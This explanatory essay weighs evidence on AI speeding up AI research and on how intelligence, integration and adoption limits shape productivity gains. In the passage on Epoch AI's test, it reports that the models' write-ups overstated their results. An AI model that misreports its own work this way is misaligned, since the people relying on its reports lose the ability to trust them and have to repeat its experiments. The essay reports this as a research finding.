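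Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, so if compute isn't growing any faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so with the same experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress has also used up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the productivity gain to about tenfold.

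On this account, a tenfold gain is as if each researcher did ten days of work every day, rather than as if there were ten times as many researchers, so it avoids the losses that *λ* describes.

Employees' estimates are similar but have changed quickly. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic staff, reported by The Decoder, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra cites informal reports of a roughly twelvefold increase by the autumn. Developers were merging eight times as much code a day as before coding agents, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times the code still implies more than twice the research output if code quality has not fallen, though not all of his colleagues agree.

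Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace doesn't show that it will compound, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would also raise the pace and then hold it there. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. This implies a loop strength of 1 − 1/1.67, or 0.4, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

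| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Naam's estimate therefore fits only the bottom of METR's range, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is close to the top. The table's figures are calculated as if the loop had already taken full effect. If the effects of recent models are still building up, the loop is stronger than these figures suggest.

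If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, Anthropic's pace should level off unless staff or compute grow faster or the loop gets stronger. If the loop is self-sustaining, the pace should keep rising even without these changes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI's loss has also been falling much faster since early 2026, though catching up on delayed work could explain that too.

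*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided the amount of work grows quickly enough. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a series helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. METR's public evidence isn't enough to tell whether this is happening at Anthropic.

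### Whether AI research is checkable

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is as checkable as mathematics. If he is right, the methods that solved famous open problems should also work for AI research. Models could propose thousands of training methods, keep the ones that pass a test and learn from their successes. Researchers can test a training method by using it to train a model and measuring the model's loss.

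Testing a pretraining method at full scale is much more expensive than checking a formal proof, because it takes a full-scale training run, while a computer can check even a very long proof in minutes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Researchers save money by experimenting on small models, but the results don't always carry over. By another estimate in the same paper, pretraining algorithms have been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones, so a small test can miss much of a method's value.

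Other parts of AI research are easy to check. A program that gives the same output in half the time is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work and least with designing new architectures. So far, models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

Epoch AI tested Patel's claim fairly directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

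The first two models could test their ideas by experiment and still fell far short, so being able to check an answer wasn't enough. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because they were compared with a human method that had worked, and most people who tried to find one would probably fail too. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is harder to excuse. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to repeat the experiments.

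Open-ended research adds the problem of deciding what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without producing an acceptable study.

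*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement by itself, asking models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would typically score within about five points of 50 per cent, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, which suggests that this kind of judgement doesn't improve automatically with those skills.

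The experiments are consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". People can choose the direction while agents write the code and run the experiments.

Poor judgement would mean that fully automated research needs more tests, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it. Suppose a laboratory can test only one idea from each pair. If people pick the better idea 77 per cent of the time and a model picks it 60 per cent of the time, the model needs 28 per cent more tests to find the same number of better ideas. A model that guesses needs 54 per cent more. A company with enough chips might be willing to run the extra tests, but this calculation holds only if every pair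 contains an idea worth testing, so the research also depends on coming up with good ideas.

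## AI in companies and laboratories

AI developers have reorganised much of their own work around their models, but most other organisations have not. Many people who study or advise these organisations think fitting AI into work now matters more than making it more capable. On this view, an insurer would gain more from reorganising its claims department around today's models than from waiting for more intelligent ones.

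Some people who say this mean that models are already better than most tasks require, so further intelligence would go to waste. Others mean that more intelligence would be useful, but something else is in short supply, such as data, machinery, permission or staff who know how to use the tools.

Both claims imply that a company which buys a better model and changes nothing else will gain little. Their implications differ for a company that has already removed the other obstacles. If models are good enough, a better one will add nothing there either, but if the obstacles were the problem, it should add a lot.

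### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. The formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a project takes 80 days of analysis and writing and 20 days of waiting for a regulator's answer. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times as fast, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28 days instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. However good the AI becomes, the project still takes at least 20 days, so it can never be more than five times as fast.

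| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of the work | 60 days | 1.7 |
| AI makes the work 10 times as fast | 28 days | 3.6 |
| AI makes the work 100 times as fast | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| AI does the work instantly | 20 days | 5 |
| AI makes the work 10 times as fast and the regulator answers in 10 days | 18 days | 5.6 |

In the original project, without AI, doubling the speed of the work saves 40 days and halving the wait saves 10. Once AI has made the work ten times as fast, halving the wait still saves 10 days, but another tenfold gain in speed saves only about 7. Whether capability or integration matters more therefore depends on how much of each a company already has.

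Drug development is the usual example of a job in which a large part stays slow. Suppose a drug takes 5 years of laboratory research and 7 years of human trials and official review. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, which is only 1.6 times as fast.

However, the formula counts only time, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better research cut the failures to seven in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if each drug took as long as before. Mukunda allows that intelligence might improve the success rate of cancer research but stresses that it can't speed up experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Patients who are already ill need shorter trials, but the number of new drugs per decade depends as much on the success rate as on the length of trials.

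### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon, and he listed five things that could limit the benefit.

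| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Find ways to learn from cells what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that orbit one another move chaotically | Very little |
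| Constraints from people | Laws on clinical trials, and habits that people are slow to change | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects the limits to hold AI back a lot at first and less over time. That depends on whether intelligence can replace the other inputs, and two standard formulas from economics show how much difference this makes. Let *I* be the amount of intellectual work and *X* the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. If output requires both, it might be 1/(0.8/*I* + 0.2/*X*), which is Amdahl's law again. If intellectual work can partly replace the rest, output might be *I*^0.8 × *X*^0.2. The weights are invented, and *X* stays at 1 in the table.

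| Intellectual work | Output if both inputs are essential | Output if one can partly replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 40 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 times | 251 times |

Returns diminish in both columns, since output always grows by less than intellectual work does, but only the middle column has a ceiling.

Amodei thinks biology will look more like the last column. He guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse their results.

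He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

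This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A researcher who has made one discovery attracts money and good students, which also help with the next. In hindsight, CRISPR stands out from the bacterial curiosities that led nowhere. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might still have needed years of experiments to find out which one was useful.

Amodei has a better answer to the objection about clinical trials. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But so many people were catching COVID-19 that the trials soon had enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked, an advantage that trials of a drug against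 ageing would not have.

He still doubts that AI could bring a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

### The Manhattan Project

Mukunda uses Amodei's question to argue against Amodei's forecast. Amodei had described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Mukunda replies that the United States already tried something similar when it gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists but that they could not have produced it alone.

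The example shows that brilliant people needed factories. But the cost of an input doesn't measure how much it contributes, since a cheap input can be essential. The project also built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which way of producing the material would work best. With better physics, it could have left out some of those plants and saved part of the 80 per cent.

Mukunda's other historical example fits his argument less well than he suggests. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their aeroplane flew. Mukunda rightly concludes that intelligence needs fast feedback, but the Wrights also beat a better-funded rival by choosing better experiments, as one would expect if the returns to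 intelligence were high.

Mukunda and Amodei agree about most of the mechanism. They disagree about how quickly the other inputs will stop being constraints, and neither has data that could settle the question.

### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor, who base their prediction about forecasting on irreducible error, make a separate argument about the economy that doesn't require any limit on what AI can do. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from a technical advance to its economic effects into four stages, which are a new method, a product, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a language model that passes the bar exam is not yet a useful product for lawyers, because their work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will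 take decades.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that cause little of the delay. Earlier software has already removed most of the delay from the steps that computers handle well, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, the gains from faster work can also cancel out. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both write twice as many documents.

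They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select these models automatically, so many people evidently had a use for them but had never picked them from the menu. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the thinking models were poorly integrated than that ordinary models were already good enough for most people.

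Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. They are right that better test scores wouldn't refute their view, but this also means that only many years of economic data can test it properly.

### Electric factories

The usual historical parallel comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power companies opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share didn't reach about half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade.

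David's explanation is the layout of factories. A steam engine drove one long shaft, and belts carried its motion to every machine, so owners built tall, cramped factories to keep the machines close to the shaft. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Few would tear down a sound building to do this, so the change had to wait until old factories wore out.

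The parallel fits AI in some ways. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and meeting is rather like an owner who swapped the engine and kept the belts. The pace of adoption so far is also more similar than it looks. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of hours is more comparable to David's measure, the share of factory power, and is about as low as that share was in 1900.

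The comparison with electrification fits less well in other ways. Companies already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, so they don't have to wait for buildings to wear out. An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory, whereas a language model can write the software that connects it to a company's records. Models also improve within months. This gives companies a reason to adopt them quickly but also a reason to wait, because a process designed around one model's weaknesses may soon be out of date.

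The parallel with electricity does not support the idea that the technology itself had stopped mattering, because electricity became much cheaper as power stations grew, and this helped make the new factories worthwhile. Electrification also ended in a productivity boom, so anyone who relies on the parallel should expect large effects from AI eventually.

### What companies report

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0 per cent of American workplaces use AI and 28.2 per cent expect to use it within six months. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. The survey counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements in the same way as a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

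Companies' profits have changed less than their use of AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*.

| McKinsey's question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation uses AI regularly in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Organisation is using AI at scale | 38% | 44% |
| AI has added anything to operating profit | about 37% | 37% |
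| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit, and its effect is significant | about 6% | about 6% |

The share using AI is much higher in McKinsey's survey than in the Census figures, partly because more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, while most American workplaces are small.

In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Several explanations could reconcile this with flat profits. People may overestimate how much time they save, or they may save time on steps that weren't delaying the work. The savings may also be real but go to customers, because if every insurer cuts its costs, competition lowers prices and profits stay the same. A flat profit share is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't raising output.

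Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful 6 per cent of the companies they surveyed fundamentally redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing steps. This agrees with David's account of the factories, but the researchers chose this group by its success. Well-run companies may be better at redesigning their work and at everything else, so the survey can't show how much another company would gain by copying them.

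### Productivity statistics

Productivity, measured as output per hour, rose in American businesses at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise within the quarter was only about 1.2 per cent, and single quarters vary a lot. Productivity was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, close to the average growth of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle.

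Some of the improvement since 2019 came before companies had AI of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff economists conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and the recent pickup probably has earlier causes. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the third quarter.

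A real effect of AI on productivity could easily be too small to see in the official statistics. Narayanan's slides estimate that AI raises labour productivity by a total of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, based on a 25 per cent gain during the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of hours in which people use it. Spread over three years, this would add at most 0.3 points a year. A routine revision raised the bureau's first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, by the same amount.

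The effect should be easier to see in the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes publishing and software, where adoption is high. It also sells much of the AI, so part of the increase could come from demand for its products rather than from using AI at work.

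### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Surveys and national statistics can't separate the effect of a better model from that of better integration, because companies usually get both together. An experiment could separate them by giving some teams a new model, some a redesigned way of working, some both, and some neither, but few studies have used a design close to this.

Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) tested how translators' work changed when only the model changed. Three hundred professional translators did 1,800 tasks, some with the help of one of 13 language models and some without. For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators finished 12.3 per cent faster and their work received better marks. So more capable models still helped them, although ten times the computation is a large increase for that much time saved.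 Translators also need almost nothing except the text, so shortages of other inputs did not slow them down.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants GPT-4, others GPT-4 with a short training session on using it, and others no AI. On tasks that suited the model, GPT-4 raised the quality of the work by 38 per cent without the training and 42.5 per cent with it. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, about 84 per cent of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those who had the model and 60 per cent of those who also had the training. Teaching people to use the same model therefore helped slightly where it was capable enough and seems to have done harm where it wasn't.

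Changing the harness can also make a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses were 30 points apart, although those tests involve games, not paid work.

METR's trials with software developers are the best-known experiments on real work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the first, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, which is a reason to distrust the 80 per cent in McKinsey's survey.

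METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

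METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged other developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

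TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If most of the missing tasks were of that kind, leaving them out would lower the average, as METR suspects.

The original developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it within a year. Over that year the models improved, coding agents replaced simpler tools and the developers gained practice, so the trials can't show which change was responsible.

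Even an ideal experiment might not show whether a new model or a new way of working matters more. If the model alone raised output by 5 per cent, the new way of working alone by 10 per cent, and both together by 50 per cent, most of the gain would come from combining them, and it would make little sense to ask which mattered more.

### Whether models are already good enough

Many apparent integration problems arise because models aren't reliable enough. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 82 per cent of the time, so the company needs staff, rules and software to check every result. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. For many purposes a few spot checks would then be enough, and the company could drop most of its checking process.

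This counts against the claim that models already exceed what most tasks need, at least for long tasks. The claim is more plausible for short ones, such as summarising an email. In some jobs, a lack of skill doesn't seem to be what keeps AI from replacing people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. According to Narayanan's slides, forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because of any ability at which radiologists are known to beat AI. If so, a more accurate program wouldn't change much, though one that could do the rest of a radiologist's job might.

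More capable models can also do some of the integration. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said that their organisations had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. A model that can build a program to fit a company's records removes one of the usual delays. The company must still give it permission to see those records, and the model can't accept legal responsibility for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say that such limits lie outside the AI system, but a company might give permission more readily to a model that has worked reliably for a long time.

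Another limitation of Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks. When a new model can do a task for the first time, the value of that task goes from nothing to something, which better integration of the old model could not have achieved. For example, no reorganisation would have allowed a company to solve the Navier–Stokes problem with GPT-3.5.

### Gains from copying and speed

Noahpinion argues that AI could raise productivity enormously even if it never thinks more deeply than people do. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling in many countries, but a company that wants more AI workers can build another data centre, just as it would buy more machines. Robots could extend this to physical work, and a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

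The blog's other main example is knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee can explain how to make them, because the skill is made up of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Noahpinion suggests that a factory could record everything its workers do with cameras and sensors, and that AI could then propose and test small improvements much faster than people can. Poorly run firms could then catch up with the best ones sooner.

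The claim about copying is sound and resembles Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence. The claim about tacit knowledge is speculative. Noahpinion says this would depend on handling a lot of data quickly and not on raw intelligence, but choosing which of a million small differences to test on a production line takes good judgement. Each test also uses materials and takes time, and workers may not want to record the skills that keep them employed. Amdahl's law also limits the gain from copying, because a million digital engineers who share one test bench will spend most of their time waiting for it.

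### What slow growth can show about intelligence

The modest productivity figures are weak evidence that intelligence has a limit or that its returns have run out, because they would probably look much the same if neither were true. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) points out that productivity gains from technological revolutions meet frictions and take time. Suppose someone starts with even odds that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, and thinks slow growth by the end of 2026 was 90 per cent likely with such a ceiling and 80 per cent likely without one. Seeing slow growth should then raise their probability of a ceiling only from 50 to 53 per cent.

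Productivity statistics also measure what people pay for, not what a machine can do. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem added almost nothing to national output, and would have added no more had the problem been ten times as hard. But if a million copies of an ordinary model took over routine office work, output could rise sharply without any machine becoming more intelligent than a clerk.

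A better test would look at places where the other inputs are plentiful. If a company had good data, quick approvals and well-designed processes, but each new model still failed to help with work it did imperfectly, that would be some evidence of a limit in the models or the task. The translators Merali studied had roughly those conditions in 2024, and better models were still helping them.
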